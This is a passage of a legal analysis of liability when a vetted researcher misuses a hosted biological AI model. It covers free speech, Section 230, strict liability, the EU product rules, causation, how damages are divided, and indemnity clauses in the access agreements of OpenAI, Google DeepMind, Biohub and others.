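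The second case was about accurate instructions. In 1993, James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The woman's former husband had hired him, and Perry had followed a book called *Hit Man*, which claimed to teach contract killing. The families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of free speech, did not block the claim. The publisher later settled.

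To get a quick ruling on free speech, the publisher had made the unusual concession that it intended criminals to use the book and had helped Perry. Judge Luttig's opinion left open whether the First Amendment might bar liability where a publisher merely knew or could foresee that someone might misuse its information.

The developer of a biological model is somewhere between the two publishers. Its information may be accurate and useful to a killer, as the murder manual's was, but the developer, like the mushroom publisher, doesn't want anyone to get hurt. Unless victims found evidence that the developer meant to help criminals, *Rice* would give them little direct support, and the developer would cite Luttig's reservation about foreseeable misuse.

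Victims do have an answer to that reservation. Luttig was concerned about people who publish to "large, undifferentiated audiences" and can't know who is reading. A developer that also operates its model under managed access has a small audience and a file on each member. (The developer could point out that its audience consists of scientists, whereas the murder manual's publisher was aiming at murderers.)

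### Free speech and chatbot output

Before reaching these questions, a court has to decide whether a model's output is speech. In *Garcia*, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words put together by a language model should count. She drew on an opinion by Justice Barrett, who had questioned whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI system selects what to remove from a website.

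A commentary published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues, by contrast, that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. If so, most tort claims over that output would fail unless the output met the Supreme Court's demanding test for inciting violence.

Lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise the issue more directly, because the victims were not the chatbot's users. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, has replied that the First Amendment can't shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to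 have ruled. A decision for OpenAI would help developers of biological models, since their models' output is also factual.

The defence may be stronger for biological models that explain things in ordinary sentences, as GPT-Rosalind does, because their output looks like speech. A model that returns only a string of letters for a protein looks more like a machine part. Its developer could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a dispute over pharmacy records in which the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. Victims could cite *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), which Luttig discussed in *Rice*. In that case, an appeals court denied First Amendment protection to a program for recording illegal bets because it was too closely involved in the crime, but the defendants had knowingly supplied the program to help bookmakers.

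### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that reversed the *Stratton Oakmont* decision, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has protected websites from many lawsuits over their users' posts, but it does not protect a company for content that the company helps create.

AI developers may struggle to rely on Section 230, because no user wrote the model's answer. Character Technologies did not raise the defence against Garcia, which a commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) took as a sign that it is probably not valid for chatbots. OpenAI didn't rely on it either in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case over a false story about a radio host. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI saw no reason to risk a bad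 ruling when it could win on other grounds.

OpenAI won the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would take the output at issue as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. A developer of biological models could use the second argument but not the first, because an on-screen warning does not protect a third party who catches a disease.

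Courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI early in a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). In July 2026, Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI-generated statements about him (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Even social media companies, which do carry other people's posts, have had trouble when plaintiffs challenged their platforms' design. A California judge sent three such cases to trial in November 2025 (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025).

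An enclave operator separate from the developer might have a better Section 230 argument than the developer, because it could say that the developer's model provided the information and the enclave only passed it on. That argument might defeat a claim about the model's answers, but probably not a claim that the operator admitted the wrong researcher or ignored an alert, because those are the operator's own acts.

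### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability on a few activities that stay dangerous even when people carry them out carefully. A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity qualifies, usually by weighing six factors from section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. No single factor is decisive. They might apply to a high-risk biological model like this:

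| Factor | Training the model | Hosting it for vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Low while nobody else can use the model | Unknown, because there is almost no record of misuse |
| Likelihood that any harm will be great | High if someone steals the model and uses it in an attack | High if a user causes an outbreak |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Doubtful, because developers can leave out data and guard the weights | Arguable, because an honest-looking researcher can pass every check |
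| Not a matter of common usage | Few organisations do it | Few organisations do it, though their users may be numerous |
| Unsuitable for its location | Hardly relevant | Hardly relevant |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Depends on what else the model is good for | Depends on how much the users' research is worth |

The newer *Restatement (Third)* reduces the test to whether the activity is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

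The most helpful precedent for victims is probably *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978). Thieves broke into an explosives store in Alaska and blew it up to hide what they had taken, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court held that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable, even though the explosion was a deliberate crime. Victims would argue that a high-risk model is also a store of something dangerous, and that no vetting can reliably exclude a determined insider. They could add that strict liability would make developers consider whether to offer the model at all, as well as how carefully to guard it.

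The developer would rely on *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Posner refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it. Carelessness had probably caused the leak, so negligence law was enough to deal with it. He also stressed that the activity, not the substance, must be abnormally dangerous. Courts have similarly refused to treat selling handguns as abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from what the buyer does later.

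The developer has the better argument about training, which harms nobody unless the model gets out or someone uses it. Hosting a model at the top of the NTI scale is a closer question, but most judges would probably still prefer negligence. Unlike a model's answers, the explosives in Alaska needed only a spark to cause harm. Judges would also be wary of calling an activity abnormally dangerous when the same model might help to produce a vaccine. *Stevens* doesn't settle the matter, because the widow had dropped her strict liability claim before the Florida Supreme Court considered her case. English victims would do worse, because *Rylands v Fletcher* requires something dangerous to escape from the defendant's land.

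### The European Union's new product rules

The EU has largely settled the dispute over software through legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it in national law. Models already on the EU market by then remain under the 1985 directive, though a later update that substantially changes a model can bring it under the new rules.

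The new directive expressly includes software, and its preamble confirms that this includes AI systems and software used through the cloud. A hosted biological model would therefore count as a product, and its developer as a manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, victims may be able to sue an importer or the developer's authorised representative instead. However, the preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. Like the victims in *Garcia*, European victims would therefore do best to base their claims on the model rather than its answer.

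The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download could therefore escape liability, while a company that keeps a similar model behind strict checks could not. That is a poor incentive. However, a company that builds the free model into its own commercial product can be liable for the model's defects.

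Any natural person can claim under the directive, including a bystander who never used the product, but companies can't. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover purely economic loss.

Victims still have to show that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The preamble gives the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses. A developer could fairly argue that a biological attack is very different. Victims would have a better argument if the developer had left out a safeguard required by EU law. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence,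 and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

If victims do prove that a defect contributed to their injuries, Article 13 says that a manufacturer's liability to them is not reduced because a third party also helped to cause the damage. In the invented case, $800 million of the harm came from illness and death. A developer with a 5% share of the fault would owe $40 million of that under a rule that limited each party to its share, but under Article 13 it could owe all $800 million and would have to try to recover the other $760 million from the other parties. The preamble's example is a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product's security, which is fairly close to a user who gets around a model's safeguards.

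The UK is not bound by the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old one and defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether a hosted model qualifies.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims get evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims who blame a university or a non-profit enclave for careless vetting therefore have to rely on each country's rules on fault and proof.

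## Proving the cause and dividing the damages

Victims who prove that an operator was careless still have to prove that its carelessness caused their injuries. The operator will probably argue that the researcher would have succeeded anyway, and that the researcher's crime was the real cause of the harm. If both arguments fail, the court has to decide how much of the damages the operator owes.

### From the model's answer to the injury

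There are five links between a model and a patient, and different people hold the evidence for each:

| Link | What the victims have to show | Who probably holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The researcher got useful answers from this model | The operator, in its logs |
| Design | The researcher relied on those answers | The researcher, or the police after a search |
| Physical production | The researcher made something harmful from the design | The home institution and its suppliers |
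| Release | The researcher released it | The police |
| Injury | It made each of these victims ill | Hospitals and public health laboratories |

Release and injury are probably the easiest links to prove, because the authorities would investigate any outbreak that looked deliberate. The links closer to the model are harder. If each of the five links in the chain were independent and 80% likely, the whole chain would be about 33% likely, but a civil claim needs more than 50%. A criminal conviction would help a great deal, but an American operator that was not a party to the trial could still dispute the part its model played.

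### The but-for test

Courts usually ask whether the victim would have escaped injury *but for* the defendant's carelessness. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the operator had been careful, not with what would have happened if the model had never existed.

Suppose the non-profit in the invented case failed to telephone the researcher's colleague. The victims have to show that the non-profit would probably have refused access if it had called. If the colleague would have praised the researcher, the missing call made no difference. An ignored alert is a better basis for a claim, but only if it came in time to prevent the harm. If the researcher got the crucial answer in February, the operator's failure to close the account in March did not cause the harm.

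Maureen Stevens faced this problem after the anthrax letters. In its 2011 motion, the U.S. government argued that a possibility of causation was not enough under Florida law, and that she could not connect any lapse in security to her husband's death without identifying the attacker. Her own expert had testified that he couldn't tell which failings led to the attacks without knowing who carried them out. The government contrasted her case with tenants' suits against landlords. In one, a tenant could sue over a broken lock even though nobody had identified her attacker, because the broken lock explained how he got in.

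Victims of a hosted model should have less trouble on this point if the operator kept logs.

### Whether the researcher needed the model

The operator can also argue that the researcher could have got the same help elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools it examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appears to describe the same analysis and says that 23% of the leading tools had high misuse potential. That is about 13 tools, about eight of them fully open source. The operator would have to show that one of those eight, or a published paper, would have given this researcher the same help as the hosted model.

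An operator that has told its funders that its model is too capable to release will find it hard to argue to a jury that a freely downloadable model was just as good.

Victims also have a legal answer from a suit over the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York. The building's owner, a public body named the Port Authority, wanted to show that better security in the car park would only have led the bombers to stage a similar attack at another time or place. Lippman (2008), writing for a New York appeals court in *Nash v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J*, rejected this argument. The trial judge had told the jury that the Port Authority would not be liable if "the same exact explosion" would have happened anyway, and nothing suggested that the bombers were ready to do anything else.

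By that reasoning, an operator needs evidence that this researcher would have used an open model instead and caused the same harm, not just that open models exist. A copy of an open model on the researcher's laptop would help, particularly if the researcher had already tested it.

But the reasoning may go too far in an epidemic. A week's delay could change who catches a disease, so almost any victim could claim they would otherwise have escaped infection. A judge might reasonably ask instead whether an outbreak of roughly the same kind and size would have happened. New York's highest court later reversed the decision on another ground, so Lippman's reasoning on causation is persuasive but not binding.

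### Measuring how much the model helped

Both sides would cite experiments on how much AI helps people with biological work. The results so far are mixed:

- *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Access to language models did not help novices complete the main set of tasks, though few people in either group finished. The models did seem to help them start tasks and get further. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.
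- *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of how well language models operate protein design tools, suggests that the best models reduce the expertise a person needs to use such tools.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes from controlled studies and benchmarks that AI may give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this.

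An operator would prefer to cite the laboratory trial, but it tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. It also studied novices, as did *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which recruited 57 people for computer-based tasks. A vetted user is normally a trained scientist, who needs less help but can do more with it because they aren't held back, as the novices were, by a lack of laboratory skills.

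Statistics of this kind can weaken a victim's case even when the model clearly helps. Suppose researchers like the one in the invented case have a 10% chance of success without the model and a 15% chance with it. Of every 15 who succeed with it, ten would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference is only one in three. If the chance of success is *p* without the model and *q* with it, the probability that the model made the difference is (*q* − *p*)/*q*. This is above 50% only if the model more than doubles the chance of success. Some American courts apply a similar doubling test to statistics about drugs and chemicals.

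The test favours operators that admit only experts. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, any success is almost certainly due to the model, but if it raises an expert's chance from 20% to 30%, an expert who succeeds would probably have done so without it.

Evidence about the particular researcher would be much better than averages. The logs might show three months of failed attempts, then a useful answer, then an order for materials the next day. Investigators could also compare the logged designs with the agent that infected people. A close match would be strong evidence if the design was unpublished, but would prove little if it was in a public database.

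Tracing an agent to its source may still leave several suspects. Before the 2001 attacks, the Army had properly sent material from Bruce Ivins's flask to the private laboratories BioPort and Battelle. The U.S. government used those shipments to argue that, if Ivins was not the attacker, the spores might have come from somewhere outside its control. A log tied to a named user would be more precise, although the researcher could claim somebody else had used the account.

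Victims have to get most of this evidence from their opponents. The operator has the logs, the developer has its safety tests, and the university has the laboratory records. In the United States, victims can demand these documents before trial, but prosecutors may hold the most important ones until the criminal case ends.

Courts occasionally relax the burden of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot hit his eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his. If a researcher used two hosted models and both operators had been careless, victims could ask a court to shift the burden in the same way. This would not help them if the other possible source was an open model whose developer had done nothing wrong.

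### The fertiliser cases

Even if the harm would not have happened without the operator's carelessness, the researcher's crime might count as a superseding cause. The operator would rely on two failed suits against fertiliser makers.

After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, victims sued ICI, alleging that it had made the bombers' ammonium nitrate and sold an explosive grade of it as fertiliser, and that one of the bombers had bought it under a false name from a farm cooperative in Kansas. Russell (1996), in *Gaines-Tabb v. Ici Explosives USA, Inc*, applied Oklahoma's test, under which a later act is a superseding cause only if it is independent of the defendant's act, is enough by itself to bring about the harm, and was not reasonably foreseeable.

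Russell held that the bombing met all three conditions and dismissed the case before trial. The fertiliser might have made the crime easier, but selling it did not compel or invite anyone to bomb a building. ICI could perhaps have foreseen that some criminal might misuse ammonium nitrate, but its typical customer was a farmer, and Russell required something more specific than a general possibility. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1998.

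Russell also drew a comparison with an earlier case in which an employee stole sulphuric acid from work and used it as a weapon. Because she had been a model employee, her employer could not reasonably have foreseen this. An operator or university whose researcher had a spotless record would cite that case.

The Port Authority's suit over the fertiliser used in the 1993 bomb failed for similar reasons, even though a safer process had allegedly been free for anyone to use since 1985. In *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, Roth (1999) held that the makers owed no duty to prevent the attack and that the bombers' acts broke the chain of causation.

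The Port Authority had also complained that the makers never told dealers to check that buyers had a lawful purpose. Managed access involves roughly the same check. Roth found no case supporting such a duty, and thought it illogical to presume that warning dealers would have stopped such determined terrorists.

One of the judges, Hoeveler, agreed with the result but warned that it rested largely on "a slender and temporal reed", the lack of foreseeability. Further attacks might create new duties for manufacturers. The same would be true of biological models, because only the first operator to face such a suit could say that nothing like this had ever happened.

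### Crimes the defendant had to guard against

In other cases, courts hold a defendant liable because the crime was what it should have prevented. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a third person's act, even a deliberate crime, doesn't excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act made the defendant's conduct negligent.

In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), for example, a decorator alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay, because theft was the obvious reason to lock the door.

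An operator of a high-risk model is more like the decorator than the fertiliser makers, which sold a farm product to the public and had no control over it afterwards. An operator knows its users' names, can close their accounts at any time, and restricts access because one of them might try to hurt people. It would make little sense for a court to excuse the operator because the researcher committed the crime that vetting was meant to prevent.

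For a low-risk tool, the operator has a fair defence that the user still had to do laboratory work to act on the model's answers. For a restricted tool, that work is part of the danger the operator foresaw. A researcher's clean record is also a weaker defence than it seems, because an operator that made proper checks and found nothing wins by having been careful, while one that made no checks can't easily rely on the record.

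Victims also don't necessarily have to show that an attack was likely. The Port Authority argued that it had no duty to prevent a bombing unless one was probable, and Lippman answered that the required likelihood falls as the possible harm gets worse. If the harm would be immense and the precaution is fairly cheap, a real possibility is enough.

However, this line of cases helps victims only if the operator owed them a duty. The decorator had a contract with the householder, and the Port Authority was a landlord whose tenants and visitors were in the building. A court that refused to follow *Stevens* could dismiss a stranger's claim without discussing superseding cause.

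### The verdict on the 1993 bombing

On 26 February 1993, terrorists detonated a van bomb in the car park beneath the World Trade Center, killing six people and injuring about 1,000. According to *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig* (Jones, 2011), 648 plaintiffs brought 174 suits against the Port Authority.

The plaintiffs' best evidence was a set of security reports from the 1980s. One of the Port Authority's study groups had described a driver leaving a bomb in the public car park and walking away, and had recommended closing the car park to the public. The Port Authority refused, partly because it would lose revenue. Only 400 of the 2,000 spaces were for the public, and a former executive director testified that the lost income would have been inconsequential.

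In 2005 a jury put 68% of the fault on the Port Authority and 32% on the terrorists. The Port Authority called this bizarre. Lippman upheld the split, reasoning that a jury should consider how much each party contributed to the harm as well as how wicked each was. He thought carelessness could deserve more blame than a terrible crime if it directly and foreseeably made that crime possible.

He distinguished two New York subway cases in which appeals courts had set aside verdicts that blamed the criminal less than the careless party. In one, a clerk fell asleep and failed to call for help during an assault. In the other, a driver going about 10 miles an hour too fast could not stop before hitting a passenger someone had pushed onto the track. Those were brief lapses by junior staff, whereas the Port Authority's managers had rejected repeated warnings.

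An operator could fall into either category. If a tired reviewer missed one alert, assigning the operator 25% or less of the blame seems reasonable. If the board read a report that nobody was reviewing alerts and decided that hiring someone would cost too much, a jury might well blame the operator more than the researcher.

NBC New York reports that New York's highest court reversed the result by four votes to three in September 2011, after most of the claims had settled. Jones held that the Port Authority's security decisions were a form of police protection, for which a public body had immunity. Antonio Ruiz, the plaintiff whose award was before the court, lost $824,100. The majority did not reject the jury's findings on causation or its division of fault, so the case remains a useful guide to how a jury might treat a private operator without that immunity.

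### Dividing the $2 billion

Each state's law determines how these percentages affect what a defendant owes. Under *several-only liability*, each defendant pays only its own share. The operator in the invented case was 25% at fault, so it owes $500 million. Under *joint and several liability*, the victims can collect everything from any one defendant, so the operator could owe the full $2 billion. Most American states have limited or abolished the traditional joint rule, but English law generally keeps it where several parties cause the same damage.

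In New York, a defendant that is 50% or less at fault can owe all of the victims' economic damages, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only its own share of non-economic damages, such as pain and suffering. A defendant more than 50% at fault can owe all of both. Sebok (2008) explains in *A New York Appeals Court Allows Victims of the 1993 World Trade* that the Port Authority, which was found 68% at fault, would therefore have had to pay all of the damages.

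Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability*, a defendant that is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owes the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as its own. The operator would therefore owe its 25% plus the researcher's 60%, or $1.7 billion, but not the university's or the developer's share.

Florida's courts reached a similar result by different reasoning. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a Walmart car park, the state's supreme court would not let the careless defendants reduce their liability by assigning fault to the gunman. Under this rule, only the careless parties share the fault. The operator has 25 of their 40 percentage points, so it would owe 62.5% of the damages, or $1.25 billion. In 2023 Florida changed the rule for many suits by people attacked on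 someone else's property, but most outbreak victims would not be suing over such an attack.

The table applies each rule to the invented case. It assumes that the victims can recover the whole $2 billion, that $600 million of it is for pain and suffering, and that section 14 covers all three organisations:

| Rule | Operator (25%) | University (10%) | Developer (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $500 million | $200 million | $100 million |
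| Florida, leaving out the researcher | $1.25 billion | $500 million | $250 million |
| New York | $1.55 billion | $1.46 billion | $1.43 billion |
| *Restatement*, section 14 | $1.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Joint and several | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

In the last three rows the amounts overlap, because the victims can't collect more than $2 billion in total.

The argument for section 14 is that several-only liability gives victims the least protection against the worst crimes. A jury is likely to put more of the blame for a worse crime on the criminal, so a defendant that carelessly failed to prevent it pays less. But section 14 is hard on a defendant that made a small mistake. A developer with 5% of the fault would owe 13 times its own share. It could argue that section 14 doesn't apply because its fault was in the model's design, not in a failure to protect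 anyone from this particular crime. That argument would be difficult to make if the design fault was a missing safeguard against misuse.

A defendant that pays more than its share can usually claim *contribution*, meaning repayment from the others. If the university paid the full $2 billion, it could claim $100 million from the developer and $500 million from the operator, but the operator has only $70 million. The researcher owns little, so the university would bear about $1.83 billion of the loss, although its share of the fault was 10%.

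## Indemnity clauses in agreements for data, materials and models

After a court divides the damages, an access agreement may let one defendant pass its share to another. Agreements for hosted biological models usually pass the operator's share to the user or the user's institution. In the invented case, such a clause could be worth $500 million or nothing to the non-profit, depending on how the parties worded it and whether the university is private or public.

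### How indemnities, disclaimers and caps work

An indemnity covers claims by outsiders. If the victims win $500 million from the operator, and the university has promised to indemnify it, the operator owes the victims and the university owes the operator. If the university has also promised to *defend* the operator, it must pay the operator's lawyers, even if the operator wins.

In the English case *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, under a contract that made the customer responsible for claims arising from the driver's work. The driver negligently killed a man, his widow won damages from the excavator company, and the company claimed the money back from the customer. The customer relied on the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which stops businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence. The Court of Appeal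 rejected this argument because the clause did not affect the widow's damages and only decided which business would pay them.

A *warranty disclaimer*, often written with the phrase "as is", removes promises about quality that the law might otherwise read into a contract. The disclaimer makes it hard for a university to sue the provider if a model's wrong answer spoils a year's work.

A *liability cap* limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. Google's cap for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, is $500.

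None of these clauses binds an injured person who never agreed to them, so Google's $500 cap wouldn't limit a claim by a stranger who caught a disease. A laboratory colleague who had accepted the same terms and then fell ill would have a harder case. English law would not let a business use the cap to limit its liability for injuries caused by its negligence. American courts vary more, but many refuse to enforce such terms after *gross negligence*, an extreme departure from ordinary care.

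### Agreements for biological samples

Universities have exchanged biological samples under standard contracts for decades. NIH published the best known, the *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (UBMTA), in 1995 because negotiating a new contract for every sample was delaying research. An organisation signs the master agreement once, and a short letter then covers each transfer.

Under the Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement (UBMTA), the provider warns that the material may be hazardous and gives no warranties. Under clause 10, the recipient "assumes all liability for damages" from its use, storage or disposal of the material, except where the law prohibits this. The provider isn't liable to the recipient for losses from the recipient's use, unless the provider's gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused them. Carleton University (2026) still uses almost the same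 language in its template.

Clause 10 is not clearly an indemnity, because the recipient doesn't promise to defend or repay the provider. The sentence protecting the provider covers claims by the recipient and claims against the recipient, but not a third party's claim against the provider. If outbreak victims sued the provider, it would have to argue that "assumes all liability" implies a promise to reimburse it. That reading is reasonable, but a careful lawyer would not want to rely on it with $500 million at stake.

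Culture collections write clearer indemnity clauses. ATCC's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2015) requires the recipient to indemnify and defend the collection and its depositors against all third-party claims related to use of the material by the recipient or anyone the recipient passes it to. The recipient's liability is reduced to the extent that ATCC's gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the claim, so the recipient still covers ATCC's ordinary negligence. ATCC limits its own total liability to the recipient to the fees paid over the previous 12 months.

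These indemnity terms would have given ATCC little protection if they had applied to Larry Wayne Harris's order in 1995, because the laboratory on his letterhead didn't exist and so couldn't indemnify anyone.

A distributor can also pass the duty to indemnify on to the end user. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *End User Agreement* for freeze-dried microorganisms derived from ATCC strains requires the end user to indemnify the distributor, the manufacturer and ATCC, as far as federal or state law permits.

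Who indemnifies whom depends mainly on who supplies the material. When Florida State University supplies it to a company, the university's form requires the company to indemnify the university, except to the extent that the university's own negligence or legal wrongdoing directly caused the loss.

### Agreements for data

Under NIH's data use certification for controlled genetic data, by contrast, no party indemnifies another. The researcher and the researcher's institution both sign the certification, and each party bears the losses that result from its own activities. NIH is liable only as far as the Federal Tort Claims Act allows. If an operator used the same terms for a biological model, it would have to pay damages for whatever share of fault a court assigned to it. The certification also requires institutions to report a data security incident within 24 hours.

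UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers, also requires the researcher's institution to sign its agreement. Researchers may not try to identify the volunteers or pass the data to people outside the approved project. If they break these terms, the main thing the charity can do in practice is withdraw access.

British trusted research environments can sometimes also rely on criminal law. The Office for National Statistics runs the Secure Research Service, which gives researchers access to government data. A researcher who unlawfully discloses personal information from it can be imprisoned for up to two years under the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007. The researcher bears this penalty personally, whereas an indemnity usually falls on the employer. But the Act is about personal information, so it would not cover a dangerous protein design.

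### Agreements for hosted models

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* includes an addendum with one of the most demanding indemnity clauses. It covers vetted organisations that use OpenAI's mainline models for biology; GPT-Rosalind has a separate application. The customer must indemnify and defend OpenAI against third-party claims arising from any use of the approved access credentials that violates the terms. A deliberate attack would violate them, because they allow only legitimate research that the customer's institution has authorised.

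The customer has to pay even if it supervised the researcher well. The words "any use" could also cover use by a thief who stole the researcher's password. The clause has no stated exception for OpenAI's own fault. It exempts only government entities that the law prohibits from agreeing to it.

The customer must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected or actual misuse. A university that spent a week discussing a colleague's complaint before reporting it would break the agreement, and victims could use the delay as evidence of carelessness. OpenAI would also know about the complaint once the university reported it, and if it then left the account open, it would face much the same difficulty as an operator that ignored its own alert.

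The addendum supplements OpenAI's general services agreement. The May 2025 version of that agreement caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid during the previous 12 months, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and the customer's bills. A later version, dated 1 January 2026, still has the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms.

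Because indemnities are exempt, a liability cap that looks equal protects OpenAI far more than its customer after an attack. Suppose a university pays $200,000 a year for access. If OpenAI's ordinary carelessness costs the university money, the university can recover at most $200,000 under the contract. But if victims win $500 million from OpenAI because a researcher misused the service, the university's promise to cover that sum has no limit. OpenAI's own uncapped indemnity covers intellectual-property claims, not injuries. Under OpenAI's service terms, its indemnities also exclude products in preview, as GPT-Rosalind was until September 2026.

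Google's terms are more favourable to users. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), which cover people who obtain the model itself, require an indemnity for unlawful use or breach of the terms. But the user doesn't have to cover a loss to the extent that Google's breach, negligence or wilful misconduct caused it. Users who are legally exempt from giving indemnities don't have to give one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), for the hosted version, contain the same exemption and, while access is free, the same $500 cap.

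The terms for ESM, a family of protein models, have changed since their owner, EvolutionaryScale, joined the non-profit research organisation Biohub in 2025. EvolutionaryScale's *Terms of Use* (2025) required non-commercial users to cover claims relating to any use of the service, including use by someone else on the same account. Users also had to disclose any work involving a "sequence of concern", meaning one linked to a dangerous organism or toxin.

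Biohub's *Terms of Use* (2026) list the kinds of claim that the user must cover, such as those arising from misuse, breach of the terms or the user's negligence. The list looks narrow, but it includes "User Content", which Biohub defines to include the model's answers, so a lawful, careful user could still have to pay if an answer led to a claim. Biohub can also take control of the case and decide whether and on what terms to settle, so a university might have to pay for a settlement it would have refused. OpenAI's general agreement instead gives control to the party that is paying.

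Misuse is easy to define under these terms. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans weapons research and the use of its services to identify or reconstruct sequences of concern. People with a reason to work with restricted sequences can apply through Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, and a review may take up to 30 days. An approved researcher could argue that Biohub had allowed the work, which would be a good answer in a dispute over an honest project that went wrong, but not if the researcher had lied about its purpose.

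Benchling, which sells software to biology laboratories, requires business customers to indemnify it. In the explanatory notes to its *AI Service Terms* (2026), the company says that customers are best placed to manage the risk because they control the data they enter, the outputs they use and the actions they request. The indemnity expressly includes claims that an output "caused harm".

This argument is fair for ordinary laboratory software but less persuasive for an enclave, where the operator chooses the users and watches what they do. Benchling itself reserves the right to monitor use and suspend accounts.

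The main differences are as follows:

| Agreement | Who covers outside claims | Exception for the provider's own fault | Cap on what the provider owes the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBMTA | Recipient "assumes all liability", but doesn't expressly promise to repay the provider | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct, for the recipient's losses | No fixed sum |
| ATCC | Recipient | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees |
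| NIH data certification | Nobody | Not needed | No fixed sum; liability follows the Federal Tort Claims Act |
| OpenAI biology addendum, with the general agreement | Customer organisation | None stated | 12 months' payments, with exceptions |
| Google DeepMind, AlphaGenome | User or organisation | Breach, negligence or wilful misconduct | $500 |
| Biohub | User, and any organisation the user represents | None stated | $100 |
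| Benchling (2026), Benchling.ai | Individual user | None stated | $100 or three months' fees, whichever is greater |

### Whether the researcher or the university made the promise

The value of an indemnity depends on who gives it. Benchling.ai is a separate, currently free service for single users. Under Benchling's terms, updated in July 2026, a researcher who signs up with a university email address is personally the contracting party, and therefore gives the indemnity, unless the university has signed a separate agreement.

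The researcher's promise to indemnify the operator would be almost worthless after an attack, because the researcher in the hypothetical case already owes the victims far more than they can collect. Its main effect might be to make the operator compete with the victims for the researcher's assets.

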